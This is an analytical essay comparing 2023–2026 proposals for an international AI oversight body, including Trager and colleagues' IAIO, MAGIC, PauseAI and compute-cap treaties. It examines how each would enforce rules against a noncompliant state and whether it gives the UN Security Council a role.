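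The drawback is that the most advanced countries would be checking their own companies. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared inspections to the certificate in a lift and said that a sign saying the building's owner had inspected it might be less credible. They use the remark to recommend the IAIO's monitoring service to countries that want to show they are meeting their obligations. It applies equally to the United States and China, which they expect to rely on their own regulators. The IAIO could better question those regulators if it also tracked who owned specialised AI chips, an option Trager and colleagues suggest.

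### Why Trager and colleagues passed over the Security Council

In reviewing how international standards gain force, Trager and colleagues write that an IAEA referral to the Security Council sometimes results in military action, and that such actions are "of course contentious, involving divergent interests of world powers", and take time. They do not mention the votes that the Council would have to hold before authorising force. When comparing the IAIO with other models, they call the referral process "highly politicized" and recommend faster responses because AI is developing so quickly.

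The point about speed is well founded. In Iran's most recent case, the IAEA Board took fifteen months to report noncompliance it had already found. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. After a similar delay, a referral might concern a model that many other developers could already match.

Trager and colleagues give two more reasons to doubt that the IAEA model would suit AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency's inspections verify only what states without nuclear weapons have declared. Also, companies and universities lead in AI, whereas governments built the first nuclear technology.

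Trager and colleagues discuss their doubts about the permanent members in a different part of the paper, on how to govern the IAIO. All five want to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, which has made the IAEA easier to run, and they have similar interests in safe aviation. Their interests in AI are "somewhat divergent". For example, a government might use the IAIO's monitoring to find out what a rival's best companies could do, and the rival would try to prevent this. The paper concludes that the IAIO may be better off outside the United Nations. It could be an independent non-profit, like the body that manages internet domain names, or a partnership between governments and private organisations, like the vaccine alliance Gavi.

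They do not mention the veto. Their argument implies that a permanent member might block measures against itself, but their concern is that rivalry would hinder the organisation's everyday work. They also note that the five permanent members share some interests in AI, such as preventing a global catastrophe and stopping smaller actors from using openly released models to threaten them. If so, the Council might act against a small country even if it could never act against one of the five.

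In a footnote, Trager and colleagues cite OpenAI's post and the paper by Ho and colleagues as examples of proposals to centralise inspection and refer violations to the Security Council. Both raise the possibility of international inspection, but neither mentions the Council. Anyone relying on the footnote would wrongly think that OpenAI's founders had said how violations should be penalised. The mistake is a little surprising, since Ho also co-wrote the paper by Trager and colleagues.

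Neither paper recommends referral to the Council. Ho and colleagues do not mention it, which could mean that they rejected the idea, took it for granted or did not get that far. A treaty based on their paper could include referral without contradicting it. Trager and colleagues considered referral and gave reasons for preferring another route, but only for civilian AI. They describe an "IAEA for AI" that covers military uses as a desirable goal that governments should pursue, but one that will take prolonged effort.

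### From a lost certificate to a closed market

Trager and colleagues chose conditional market access, in which countries trade freely in AI only with certified partners. The IAIO's role ends once it publishes its judgment, and each participating country then applies its own trade laws.

Those laws would allow imports of AI products only if every country in the supply chain was certified. Trager and colleagues want the ban to cover any goods whose supply chains "embody AI", which could include far more than chatbots and other software. If a manufacturer used an uncertified country's AI to design a drug or a machine part, participating countries could refuse to import the product, so a country that sold little AI abroad might still lose a lot of trade.

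Participating countries would stop exporting specialised chips, models and AI products to uncertified countries. They could coordinate through a group like those that already control exports of missile and chemical weapons technology, whose members share information and agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. Certification would be necessary for these exports but would not guarantee them, because governments also restrict trade for strategic reasons. This weakens the incentive for China in particular, which has less reason to earn or keep a certificate if the United States would withhold its best chips anyway.

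Customs officers would also struggle to apply this ban. They can inspect a shipment of chips, but software crosses borders online, and a machine part looks the same whichever model designed it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is hard to control and say export control systems will have to evolve. They also discuss chain-of-custody auditing, which the Forest Stewardship Council uses to trace certified wood between certified businesses. Similar records could be used to trace an AI model through a supply chain, provided the companies involved kept them honestly.

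International trade law could also be an obstacle, because it limits how far governments can discriminate between trading partners. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would probably be legal. The main agreements allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A World Trade Organization panel would consider how important the goal was, how much the ban contributed to it, how severely the ban restricted trade and whether a milder measure was reasonably available. The goal should easily qualify as important, but Trager and colleagues admit that the ban's contribution and the lack of a milder alternative would depend on how the ban was designed. The agreements also rely heavily on international standards, so a ban based on the IAIO's judgment should be easier to defend than one that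 a single government devised.

The trade agreements also exempt measures that a country takes to meet its UN Charter obligations on peace and security. A trade ban ordered by the Security Council would therefore have especially strong legal protection, although the IAIO plan does not depend on such an order.

### The aviation, shipping and finance precedents

Both papers rely on three existing organisations to show that states can enforce international standards through their own laws. The precedents support the general idea, but some of the penalties are milder than either paper suggests.

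The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards and audits how well countries oversee their airlines. Ho and colleagues write that states bar flights from countries without "ICAO-certification", and Trager and colleagues write that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can stop a noncompliant country's airlines from operating in the United States. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency itself assesses foreign regulators against ICAO standards, usually during a visit of about a week. Before assigning a rating, it invites the country to discuss any failings. If the country fails, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States, but those already flying there may continue at their existing level.

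A similar AI rule would let a violator keep selling its current products but not launch new ones, a much gentler penalty than closing the market. Under the American practice, a national regulator judges other countries. Trager and colleagues would give that job to the IAIO, although they would also let countries run their own assessments.

The law also differs. Under the international aviation treaty, an airline needs a country's permission to run scheduled flights there, so the United States is withholding permission it never had to give. A government that bans goods, by contrast, has to justify the ban under trade law.

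In April 2022 the FAA (2022) downgraded the safety rating of Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, because Russia's regulator did not meet ICAO standards. Russia could not veto the decision, since the United States was applying its own rules. But no airline was running scheduled flights between the two countries at the time, so the downgrade had no service to restrict. The case shows that a national regulator can issue such a judgment against a major power, but not how much a downgrade would affect a country that still had flights to the United States.

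National governments can also act quickly. Trager and colleagues recall that in 2015, the United Kingdom stopped all flights to and from the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh after a Russian charter flight from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Other countries could then consider doing the same. ICAO's role in such cases is to investigate and propose improvements.

ICAO has some powers that neither paper discusses. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, member states can suspend the voting power of a country that defaults on its responsibilities. Every member state must also keep an airline out of its airspace if ICAO's governing Council decides that the airline is defying a final ruling. Both powers belong to a procedure for settling disputes between states.

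In a passage about the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) audits, Trager and colleagues quote an IMO warning that noncompliance can have "serious and far reaching" consequences. They apply it to countries that fail to meet key IMO standards. In IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security*, the warning is about one security code for ships and ports, which governments adopted after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. IMO states there that it "will not impose any penalties" and keeps no blacklist. Governments enforce the code by detaining ships without a valid certificate, restricting their operations or turning them away. Ships that have called at a noncompliant port may face extra checks and delays at the next port, so their owners have a reason to avoid noncompliant ports.

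Ships have to come to port officials, which gives those officials an advantage that AI regulators would lack. The shipping rules also entitle owners to compensation if officials unduly delay a ship. Trager and colleagues propose nothing similar for AI companies that lose sales because of a mistaken judgment about their country.

Finance has the most graduated system. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, checks countries' laws and how well they work in practice. Countries on its "grey list" have agreed to fix their failings by set dates. In June 2026, FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to that list and removed Algeria and Namibia after visits confirmed their progress (FATF, 2026). FATF calls on governments to apply extra checks to countries on its "black list" and, in the most serious cases, to take countermeasures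 (*High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, 2025). Governments and banks then decide how to treat those countries' money.

A grey list would let the IAIO warn a country whose regulator was slow or inexperienced without immediately cutting it off from the world's chips. But a country that was deliberately protecting an illegal project could use the warning period to finish it. Trager and colleagues describe FATF's lists as its version of certification, but they do not say whether the IAIO should have an intermediate rating.

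### Making enforcement a condition of certification

Any plan that leaves penalties to states must give those states a reason to act. A country that cuts off a trading partner loses trade, while every other country benefits from the partner's improved behaviour. Each government would therefore prefer that others impose the penalty, and the violator may go unpunished.

Trager and colleagues propose making enforcement part of what the IAIO certifies. To obtain a certificate, a country would have to write the import and export restrictions into its own law. If it repealed them or exempted a violator, it would no longer qualify, which would put its own trade at risk. The restrictions would apply automatically to any country that lost its certificate, and governments that wanted to spare the violator would have to change the rules. They write that this associates the collective-action problem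 with "avoiding enforcement rather than enforcement". They say a similar requirement has worked well in parts of shipping regulation, and cite a study which found that treaties with trade or finance provisions are the most likely to achieve their aims.

The most original part of the paper is its plan for governments to decide most of their response to a violation years in advance, when they pass their trade laws and do not yet know which country will break the rules. The IAEA's rules leave that response open, and under Article XII.C governments start deciding what to do after the agency reports a violation.

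The arrangement would be harder to set up than a voluntary one, because legislators would have to commit to restricting trade with countries they might later want to protect. It could also collapse suddenly. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key country left, it could set off a "cascade" that reduced the agreement to its voluntary version, "if it survived at all". They do not explain how, but it would probably happen through trade. If a large economy left, every remaining member would have to restrict AI trade with it. Some would depend on that economy more than on the other members and would leave too, and each departure would make leaving more attractive to the next country.

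The threat of exclusion therefore works well against a country that needs the group more than the group needs it. But automatically excluding one of the largest AI powers could damage the agreement more than it hurts the violator.

### Both papers and the test case

The organisation Ho and colleagues proposed would initially respond to the test case according to how much monitoring governments had accepted. Under self-reporting, it would have no right to see State A's data centre, regardless of the electricity records. If it reviewed national regulators, it could ask why State A's regulator had missed the training run. State A's refusal would clearly break a commitment only if the state had agreed to data-centre inspections.

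The paper does not specify what would happen next. Other governments could decide that State A was no longer participating and withdraw the benefits of taking part. In version two, where State A is not a permanent member of the Security Council, losing access to chips and to the Collaborative's models might be enough to change its mind. In version one, State A could be the United States or China and would have its own models. State A would not need a veto in either version, because the plan assigns nobody to decide on a penalty.

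Under Trager and colleagues' plan, the company would have broken State A's licensing law by training above the threshold without telling the regulator. A data-centre operator that failed to report the run would have broken it too. If State A punished them, it would meet the IAIO's requirements and could keep its certificate. The company's violation would become an international matter only if State A failed to act on it. This deals with a problem in IAEA-style agreements, which bind states even though a private company did the training.

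In the test case, State A protects the company. The IAIO would have no general right to enter the data centre, because it monitors companies only when their government asks. But it could refuse to certify a country that would not show how it was enforcing the rules. It would not have to prove anything about the model to do so, as under the IAEA's rules on refused inspections.

The procedure for withdrawing a certificate is much less clear. Trager and colleagues specify no deadline, voting rule or right of appeal. They do suggest giving the most advanced AI countries more say in running the IAIO, as the IAEA does for countries with advanced nuclear technology, so State A might have a vote on its own certificate. They list consensus decision-making as one way to give powerful states more influence, but it would let State A block the decision and bring back the veto the plan was supposed to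 avoid.

If State A did lose its certificate in version two, participating countries would quickly stop selling it advanced chips and stop buying its AI products. The condition on their own certificates would discourage them from making exceptions. But the company would still have the model and could use it at home or sell it to countries outside the agreement.

The import rule also has a gap. In one passage, Trager and colleagues propose that countries require any AI used in developing a product to have been "trained in an IAIO-certified jurisdiction". State A was still certified when the company trained its model. Unless the rule depended on State A's status on the day of import, the ban might allow the illegal model through and block only models trained later.

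In version one, the outcome depends on whether the other members would rather lose State A or the agreement. If State A were the United States, the other members would have to give up American AI and goods made with it, and an export ban would have little effect on a country that controls much of the chip supply chain. A cascade would be most likely in this case. If State A were China, most of the additional pressure would come from the import ban, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China. China could not veto the import ban in the Security Council, but it could restrict trade in return.

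In both versions, State A could also defend itself by announcing that the company had trained the model for the military or intelligence services, under the government's direct authority. The training run would then no longer count as civilian AI, so the IAIO's standards would not apply to it.

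## Proposals that gave the agency its own power to stop AI systems

Under Trager and colleagues' plan, an international organisation would publish a judgment and governments would act on it. Other proposals from 2023 would have let the international body itself order an AI system to stop. OpenAI's founders had briefly suggested this when they wrote about restricting deployment. On paper, this power goes well beyond those of the IAEA. Their authors differed over who would have to obey the order, and most wrote little about what would happen if nobody did.

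### Chowdhury's binding decisions

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who had led Twitter's work on machine learning ethics, called for a global body on generative AI in *AI desperately needs global oversight*, a Wired opinion article from April 2023. She argued that the disruption from generative AI would be too much for any single government to handle, and that companies were unable and unwilling to deal with it.

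*International AI Institutions* quotes her account of the body's powers. The body would take advice from industry but make "independent binding decisions that companies must comply with". These decisions could cover how a company developed, deployed or used a model, and the body could require design changes or halt the model's use. All companies that create or use generative AI would fund it, with no conditions attached.

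The funding rule would stop a company from using its contribution to bargain over a decision. But the body would need governments' help to collect money from companies that did not want to pay, even before it issued its first order.

Chowdhury's body would have authority over companies, which suits a technology that companies develop. The review mentions no equivalent power over governments, so the body apparently could not act against a government that trained its own model or told a company to ignore an order.

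In June 2023 she described the article to a congressional committee as "outlining an IAEA for AI", although the body it proposed would have more power than the IAEA, which gives companies no orders. Her recommendations to the committee were more cautious than the article's. In her *Submitted Written Testimony for Full Committee Hearing* (2023), she wrote that a global body must respect national sovereignty, deal only with the biggest cross-border problems and have "some degree of enforceability where appropriate". She did not specify the degree or who would decide when enforcement was appropriate. The difference may be partly due to her audience, since American legislators would have had to let an outside body halt American products. The two positions are compatible if governments agree in advance, by treaty, to let the body's orders apply on their territory. Without such a treaty, the body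 could not halt a model over a government's objection and still respect that country's sovereignty.

### The Geotechnology Stability Board

Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI developer Inflection, and Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought nuclear arms control was a poor model for AI. In *The AI power paradox*, published in Foreign Affairs in August, Suleyman and Bremmer (2023) pointed out that private companies control AI systems, and that these systems are far easier to copy or steal than nuclear weapons. Meta's Llama-1 had leaked online within days of its debut that March. Because a single dangerous model could do enormous damage, they wanted rules with no gaps anywhere, "with entry easy enough to compel participation and exit costly enough to deter noncompliance".

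That phrase conflates leaving an agreement with breaking it. A state that cheats but stays in faces no penalty for leaving unless the other members expel it. Suleyman and Bremmer did not say what the penalty would be or who would impose it. That December, they repeated the principle in *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), an article for the IMF's magazine, again without specifying a penalty.

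The August essay proposes at least three regimes. One is a scientific panel, which would have nothing to enforce. Another would manage the rivalry between the United States and China, with "guardrails proposed and policed by a third party". The third party could monitor chips and data centres using methods from arms control. "Policed" suggests something stronger than monitoring, but Suleyman and Bremmer did not identify the third party or explain what it should do if it caught either country in a violation. They wrote that both governments regarded AI as a zero-sum contest and would have seen a pause as unilateral disarmament. Neither was therefore likely to accept strict enforcement.

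The remaining regime, the Geotechnology Stability Board, would respond to AI emergencies. It would deal directly with the large technology companies so that they could not escape regulation by choosing where to register. It would also be responsible for open-source AI, which anyone can download. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous model, the board would need the "clear authority—and ability" to take it down or to direct national authorities to do so.

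Suleyman and Bremmer were right to mention authority and ability separately. The authority would come from government support. They did not explain how the agency would get the ability, which is harder because a website can delete a file but not the copies that people have already downloaded. *International AI Institutions* raises a similar doubt about emergency bodies in general, saying they may act too slowly once a dangerous system is in use.

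The proposed AI board takes its name and structure from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), where central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate policy. The FSB is not based on a treaty, and its policies are not legally binding. They take effect because the officials who agree on them also have the authority to carry them out at home. An AI board with the same powers could request a takedown but could not order one. Suleyman and Bremmer said, however, that all three regimes would have to be "novel in design". This one would need a treaty, or a law in each country, to make websites obey it.

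They also wrote that "states should always retain final veto power over policy decisions". The sentence comes from a passage about including technology companies in governance, and it reassures governments that the companies will not outvote them. This context fits a narrow reading of the veto better than a broad one, which would let any government refuse a takedown order and so leave a gap in the rules. An emergency order about one model is also arguably not a "policy decision". Even so, a government could use its veto earlier, to block the policy that gave the board its powers. They also do not explain what would happen if a national authority ignored a direction from the board.

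Suleyman and Bremmer did not mention the Security Council in their essay. They referred to the United Nations only when discussing its climate panel, which they wanted to imitate, and Guterres's call for an AI watchdog. They suggested one forceful measure, that Washington and Beijing cooperate against the spread of dangerous AI, including with "interventionist cybertools". They did not define the term, but it presumably means breaking into computers to disable or delete a model. The two governments would use these tools themselves, without needing an order from the board.

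Two months later, both men published a proposal for a much weaker institution with Dario Amodei, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and three others. The *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) described a panel that would assess the evidence on AI safety and avoid acquiring any regulatory authority. It developed the scientific part of the August essay and did not rule out the rest, but the two men published no comparable follow-up that year on the board with the power to take down models.

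### A single lawful builder

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) argued that dangerous models should be stopped before they are trained, because an advanced model might improve rapidly during training and checking the finished system would be too late. They proposed making it illegal for anyone except MAGIC, a single secure international facility, to train models above a threshold. They suggested 10²⁴ operations, the same threshold that Trager and colleagues used in their example of a licence requirement.

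The idea of an international monopoly goes back to the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an Atomic Development Authority control of nuclear activities. Inside its own facilities, MAGIC would have more direct power to stop AI than any other body proposed in 2023, because it would run the training itself and could abort a run.

Outside MAGIC itself, member states would require cloud-computing companies to block large training runs and would verify that other members were doing the same. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this would need no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track how much computing their customers use. In the longer run, members would keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them. The restrictions would apply to non-members and to members that broke the rules. *Taking control*,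 a related paper by Miotti and Wasil (2023), included preventing others from illegally developing advanced AI among MAGIC's own tasks.

The monopoly would therefore depend on export controls to restrain a state that never joined. These could slow a country that had to import its chips, but they would be a poor deterrent because members would impose them on every outsider, whether or not it was training a forbidden model. An outsider might also have enough chips already. Hausenloy and colleagues noted that most commercial buyers could purchase chips in 2023 and that nobody was tracking them. The rule for cloud companies would not affect a foreign government that owned its data centres.

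A single successful outsider would be a serious problem because MAGIC would be slow by design. It would first try to build provably safe systems that were only as capable as existing ones, and would stop whenever it could not prove they were safe. Hausenloy and colleagues concede in a footnote that the safer designs they have in mind "cannot compete" with conventional models trained on more computing power. A state outside the agreement could therefore overtake MAGIC, the only lawful developer. Export controls that merely delayed that state by a few years would be useful only if MAGIC's safety research made good progress in that time.

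Hausenloy and colleagues also offered benefits for joining, such as a share in MAGIC's scientific discoveries. This would be weak pressure, at least at first. One of their examples is a cure for cancer, which members would find very hard to keep from patients in other countries. They also cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, to show that a large project can keep secrets, but if that is true, a state could also hide a large project from MAGIC.

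Hausenloy and colleagues said they would not address political feasibility or the rules needed to enforce the ban. They imagined that the United States and a few other countries, which together oversaw most advanced AI development, would begin with national bans and build a treaty on them. The paper mentions the Security Council only in the title of a UN press release in its references.

Even some people who want strict limits criticize the monopoly. PauseAI objects that it would create a single point of failure. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and decided against exempting an international laboratory from the treaty they proposed. Under that treaty, a network of government safety institutes would judge whether a model posed an unacceptable risk, and if it did, member states would have to ensure that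 its development paused. This separates the decision from its enforcement, much as the IAEA's rules do, but the experts' judgment would oblige governments to act.

### PauseAI's approval agency

*International AI Institutions* reported in 2023 that PauseAI wanted an International AI Safety Agency to approve large training runs and the deployment of AI systems. The October 2024 version of the proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would require approval for training runs above a set size, for example one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). That threshold is low enough to cover many ordinary models. The proposal would also forbid any model more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, unless its safety could be guaranteed.

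PauseAI's proposal would require every UN member state to sign the treaty, and it assumes that none would stay outside. It lists many ways to detect a forbidden training run, including energy monitoring, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories, but it contains no penalty for going ahead with a run without approval.

PauseAI discusses penalties on an undated page, *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* It argues that countries that do not comply "should be punished", that economic sanctions may be enough, and that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases. The page does not specify who would decide on sanctions or intervention. PauseAI also expects that uncooperative states will be unable to get the hardware they need, because the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the chip supply.

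This proposal is much blunter than anything in Chowdhury's testimony or Suleyman and Bremmer's essay. It leaves a large gap between refusing an application and going to war, and it gives the agency no role after the refusal.

### An order with no police behind it

Speed is a good reason to let an agency give orders directly. The IAEA Board took over a year to report Iran, whereas Llama-1 leaked within days. If people are already downloading a dangerous model, an official who can call the website hosting it will do more good than a board that has to schedule a vote. Asking a company to remove a file would also be easier than accusing a government of breaking a treaty, which is a serious diplomatic act that the government's allies will resist.

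Direct orders would also suit an industry in which a developer may register in one country, train its models in another and sell them worldwide. Suleyman and Bremmer expected that dealing directly with the largest companies would make enforcement more effective, because a few of those companies decided what the most powerful models could do and who could use them.

An international agency has no police. A company usually obeys a regulator because a court can fine it or send officers to its offices, and both the court and the officers belong to the state where the company operates. If that state supports the agency's order, its own regulator could have issued the same one, and if not, the company can safely ignore it. Even MAGIC, which would own its computers, would depend on the country where it was built. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested somewhere like Singapore, whose government could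 presumably shut or seize the facility.

The objection is largely right, but direct powers would still be useful. Many governments would be willing to stop a dangerous model but have no experts who could recognise one, or would take weeks to agree on what to do. A binding order from a body they had already agreed to trust would save them that time. It would also help a company that wanted to cooperate justify doing so to shareholders who did not. Direct powers would therefore help most with accidents, leaks and slow governments, and least with a government that had decided to protect a violator.

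Suleyman and Bremmer came closest to explaining how an order to stop an AI system would bind a company. Their board could direct national authorities instead of acting alone, and they wanted AI companies to sign international agreements alongside states. A company that signed would have promised to obey the order, though a court would still have to enforce that promise.

Later writers tried to avoid the need for police by controlling the computers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors include Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI, proposed a global "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power. If advanced chips needed regular permission to keep running, for instance, an agency could stop a training run by withholding permission, without anyone entering the building. Scholefield and colleagues caution that controls built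 into hardware need more research and may mean replacing or modifying chips already in use. Such controls would also shift the agency's dependence to the countries that design and make the chips.

Another approach is to have inspectors present before a violation occurs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. American and Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve any large training run, and a technical body would monitor the run and could pause it, according to a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Unlike a takedown order, a pause during training could prevent a dangerous model from existing. But MIRI says the plan relies on "existing state assets and legal frameworks" for enforcement, and Scher and colleagues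 acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

### State A ignores the order

In the test case, Chowdhury's body would order the company to stop using the model, and could do so on the day inspectors discovered the training run. State A would tell the company to keep using it. A company with customers abroad might hesitate, in case other governments enforced the order in their own markets, but one that worked mainly for State A would have no reason to. State A's seat on the Security Council would not matter, because the order would fail before anyone asked the Council for help.

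The Geotechnology Stability Board would have little to do at first, because its clearest power is over models that somebody has uploaded, and this one is in a data centre that State A has closed to inspectors. If the company released the model openly, the board could have it removed from websites in cooperative countries, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded it.

Under the rest of Suleyman and Bremmer's plan, if State A were not a permanent member, the United States and China might agree to use their cybertools against its data centre. This could destroy the model without State A's consent if they found every copy, but State A would probably regard it as an attack. If State A were the United States or China, the third party policing their agreement would report the violation to the other country, which would have to decide alone whether to respond.

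Under MAGIC, the threshold run would have been illegal even if State A had declared it. If State A had joined, the other members could cut off its chip supplies, but it would keep the finished model. If it had never joined, it would have broken no promise, and the export controls would already be in force. MAGIC could hardly survive without the United States, because its founders would lose both the leading developers and much of their control over chips. Without China, it would survive only as long as the controls kept China's models behind MAGIC's.

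PauseAI's agency would have had to approve the run in advance, so State A's failure to apply would be enough to establish a violation. The agency's members could then impose sanctions on State A. In version two, sanctions might persuade State A to open the data centre, and if they failed, PauseAI's last resort would be military intervention. In version one, that would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country to stop it from keeping an AI model, and State A could veto any Security Council resolution authorising the attack.

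## Proposals that involved the Security Council

PauseAI listed military intervention as a last resort but did not say who could authorise it. Under the UN Charter, the Security Council makes that decision, unless a state is defending itself. Even so, few proposals for an AI agency gave the Council a role. A legal scholar had proposed one before 2023. One draft treaty from 2023 required governments to send the Council reports, and a draft from 2025 listed an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before attacking a data centre.

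### Nindler's agency and Chesterman's

Reinmar Nindler proposed an International Enforcement Agency that would draft safety protocols and carry out a treaty on safe AI research. According to the review *International AI Institutions*, the agency was meant to "accelerate and enlarge" AI's contribution to peace, health and prosperity. Nindler took this aim from the IAEA Statute, replacing atomic energy with AI. In extreme cases, according to the review, the agency's enforcement could be backed by force under the Security Council's Chapter VII powers.

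This proposal directly addresses what happens when a state refuses to cooperate, but it is conditional because no agency can commit the Security Council's members to vote for force. The phrase "extreme cases" also leaves open a wide range of responses between a broken safety protocol and a war. Chapter VII of the UN Charter provides some of them, since the Council may order sanctions before force.

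Other early writers wanted the new agency itself to have enforcement powers. *International AI Institutions* describes a plan by Turchin and co-authors for a UN-backed agency that would be "functionally equivalent to a world government", at least for containing AI. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy proposed a watchdog with the legal authority to intercept and halt unlawful attempts to build human-level AI. Nindler's plan would have required much less of governments, because it relied on an existing body whose powers they had already accepted.

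Simon Chesterman's proposed International Artificial Intelligence Agency is harder to classify. Chesterman also drew on the IAEA and wanted the agency to have "a clear and limited normative agenda, with a graduated approach to enforcement", which suggests mild responses at first and heavier ones later. According to the review, the agency would draw up safety standards, develop the forensic skills to trace "rogue" AI to those responsible, share information about such systems and give early warning of emergencies. None of these tasks is a penalty, though all four would help governments decide how to respond to a violation.

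The review does not mention the Security Council in connection with Chesterman either. It reports that he saw a lesson in the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees the agency's work continuously, while the General Conference meets once a year. An exact copy of the Board would also have to report violations to the Council. But Nindler is the clearer precedent, because admiring how the Board supervises its staff is not the same as proposing referral.

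Chesterman's main "red line" covered autonomous weapons without meaningful human control and, more broadly, AI systems that posed a real risk of becoming uncontrollable. It would have suited the Council because weapons are a matter of international security. But the permanent members include the world's largest military powers, so they would be among the most likely to cross the line.

### What The Elders borrowed from the nuclear regime

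In May 2023 The Elders called for an International AI Safety Agency, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA as models. *International AI Institutions* reports that The Elders wanted the agency to manage powerful AI "within robust safety protocols" and to ensure that its use was consistent with international law and human rights treaties.

Whether the Elders meant to include referral to the Security Council depends partly on which model one looks at. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no article on penalties and mentions the Council only in its rules on withdrawal. The duty to report violations to the Council comes from the IAEA Statute. The Elders' aims don't settle the question either, because governments usually deal with breaches of human rights treaties through committees and courts, though the Council has sometimes acted on the worst abuses.

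The call is therefore weak evidence that The Elders wanted a role for the Council. Still, anyone drafting a treaty modelled on the IAEA would have to decide whether to keep Article XII.C. The same is true of everyone who invoked the IAEA in 2023, including OpenAI's founders. Trager and colleagues misread the founders' post as proposing referral to the Council.

The Elders proposed that governments use the UN General Assembly to ask the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, to draft the treaty. The Security Council's permanent members have no veto in the Assembly, so none of them could block the request on its own. The Commission is thorough but can be very slow. It spent roughly half a century on its articles about the responsibility of states for wrongful acts, which it finished in 2001.

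### The compute-cap treaty

The clearest role for the Council in 2023 appears in a draft treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, set out in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti 2023). The treaty would ban AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10²⁴ operations, and regulate those above a "Danger Threshold" a thousand times lower. The ban covers both military and civilian systems, so a government could not escape it by moving a project into its defence ministry, as it could under Trager and colleagues' plan.

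Article II(5) obliges each state to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats and report to the Security Council those cases "in which an individual or group is suspected of developing or using" highly dangerous AI systems, or of attempting to. The same wording appears in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the copy that Miotti's co-drafter posted online.

Unlike in an IAEA referral, governments would report directly to the Council, because the treaty does not create an agency. They would report on suspicion, whereas the IAEA's Board has to find that a violation occurred or that its inspectors cannot verify the facts. That makes the procedure much faster. It also means that the Council might receive many accusations, some made in bad faith, with no inspectors to assess them.

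The clause is also narrow. A company is certainly a "group", but a government running its own project may not be. The duty to report applies only to "highly dangerous" systems. The treaty defines "dangerous" systems as human-level AI, superintelligence and anything that poses severe security risks, but it doesn't explain what "highly" adds. A company could therefore exceed the Moratorium Threshold, which its government had promised to ban companies from doing, without anyone having a clear duty to tell the Council.

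Article VIII requires states to report "suspected noncompliance with the Treaty" but does not say to whom. The preceding paragraph sets up a hotline between national leaders, which a government might use first if it suspected another of cheating.

The treaty does not provide for anything after the Council receives a report. Its other articles on enforcement leave the work to states:

- **Article IV** requires them to develop and regularly test emergency plans, for example for stopping a training run as it crosses the threshold or cutting off online access to a dangerous model.
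- **Article V** requires "appropriate measures to ensure the enforcement of this treaty", and self-reporting of where large concentrations of advanced chips are.
- **Article VI** commits them to negotiate in good faith over an agency whose main purpose would be effective enforcement. What powers it would have is left for the negotiations.

The emergency plans are the most practical of these measures, because a government that has rehearsed shutting down a data centre can do it quickly. But they help only where the government wants to stop the run.

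Article XII of the treaty provides a second, less obvious route to the Council. Under it, states are to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means, "in accordance with Article 33 of the Charter". Article 33 is in Chapter VI, and Article 37 of the same chapter requires states that fail to settle a dispute likely to endanger international peace to refer it to the Security Council. The treaty's drafters may not have had this route in mind, but it matters because a permanent member cannot veto a Chapter VI recommendation about a dispute to which it is a party.

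Miotti lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention among the draft's sources, but the draft gives the Council a smaller role than either treaty does. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members collectively bring especially grave cases to the Council after an international body has examined them. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty must give the Council three months' notice and its reasons. The draft copies most of that withdrawal clause but requires six months' notice, given only to the UN Secretary-General. A state whose company had trained a forbidden model could lawfully leave within half a year without informing the Council.

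### A commission to watch compliance

Miotti also credits another 2023 draft, Tolga Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan in which a Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models above 10²³ operations, and nobody, including the laboratory, could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The treaty's main institution would be an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

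Scholefield and colleagues concentrate on the thresholds and institutions, and their account of the plan includes neither a penalty nor a role for the Council. An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, called for a similar combination of compute thresholds, a shared laboratory and a commission. The commission would be responsible "for monitoring treaty compliance", but the letter's list of core components does not cover what governments should do with the commission's findings.

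### Drafts from 2025 and 2026

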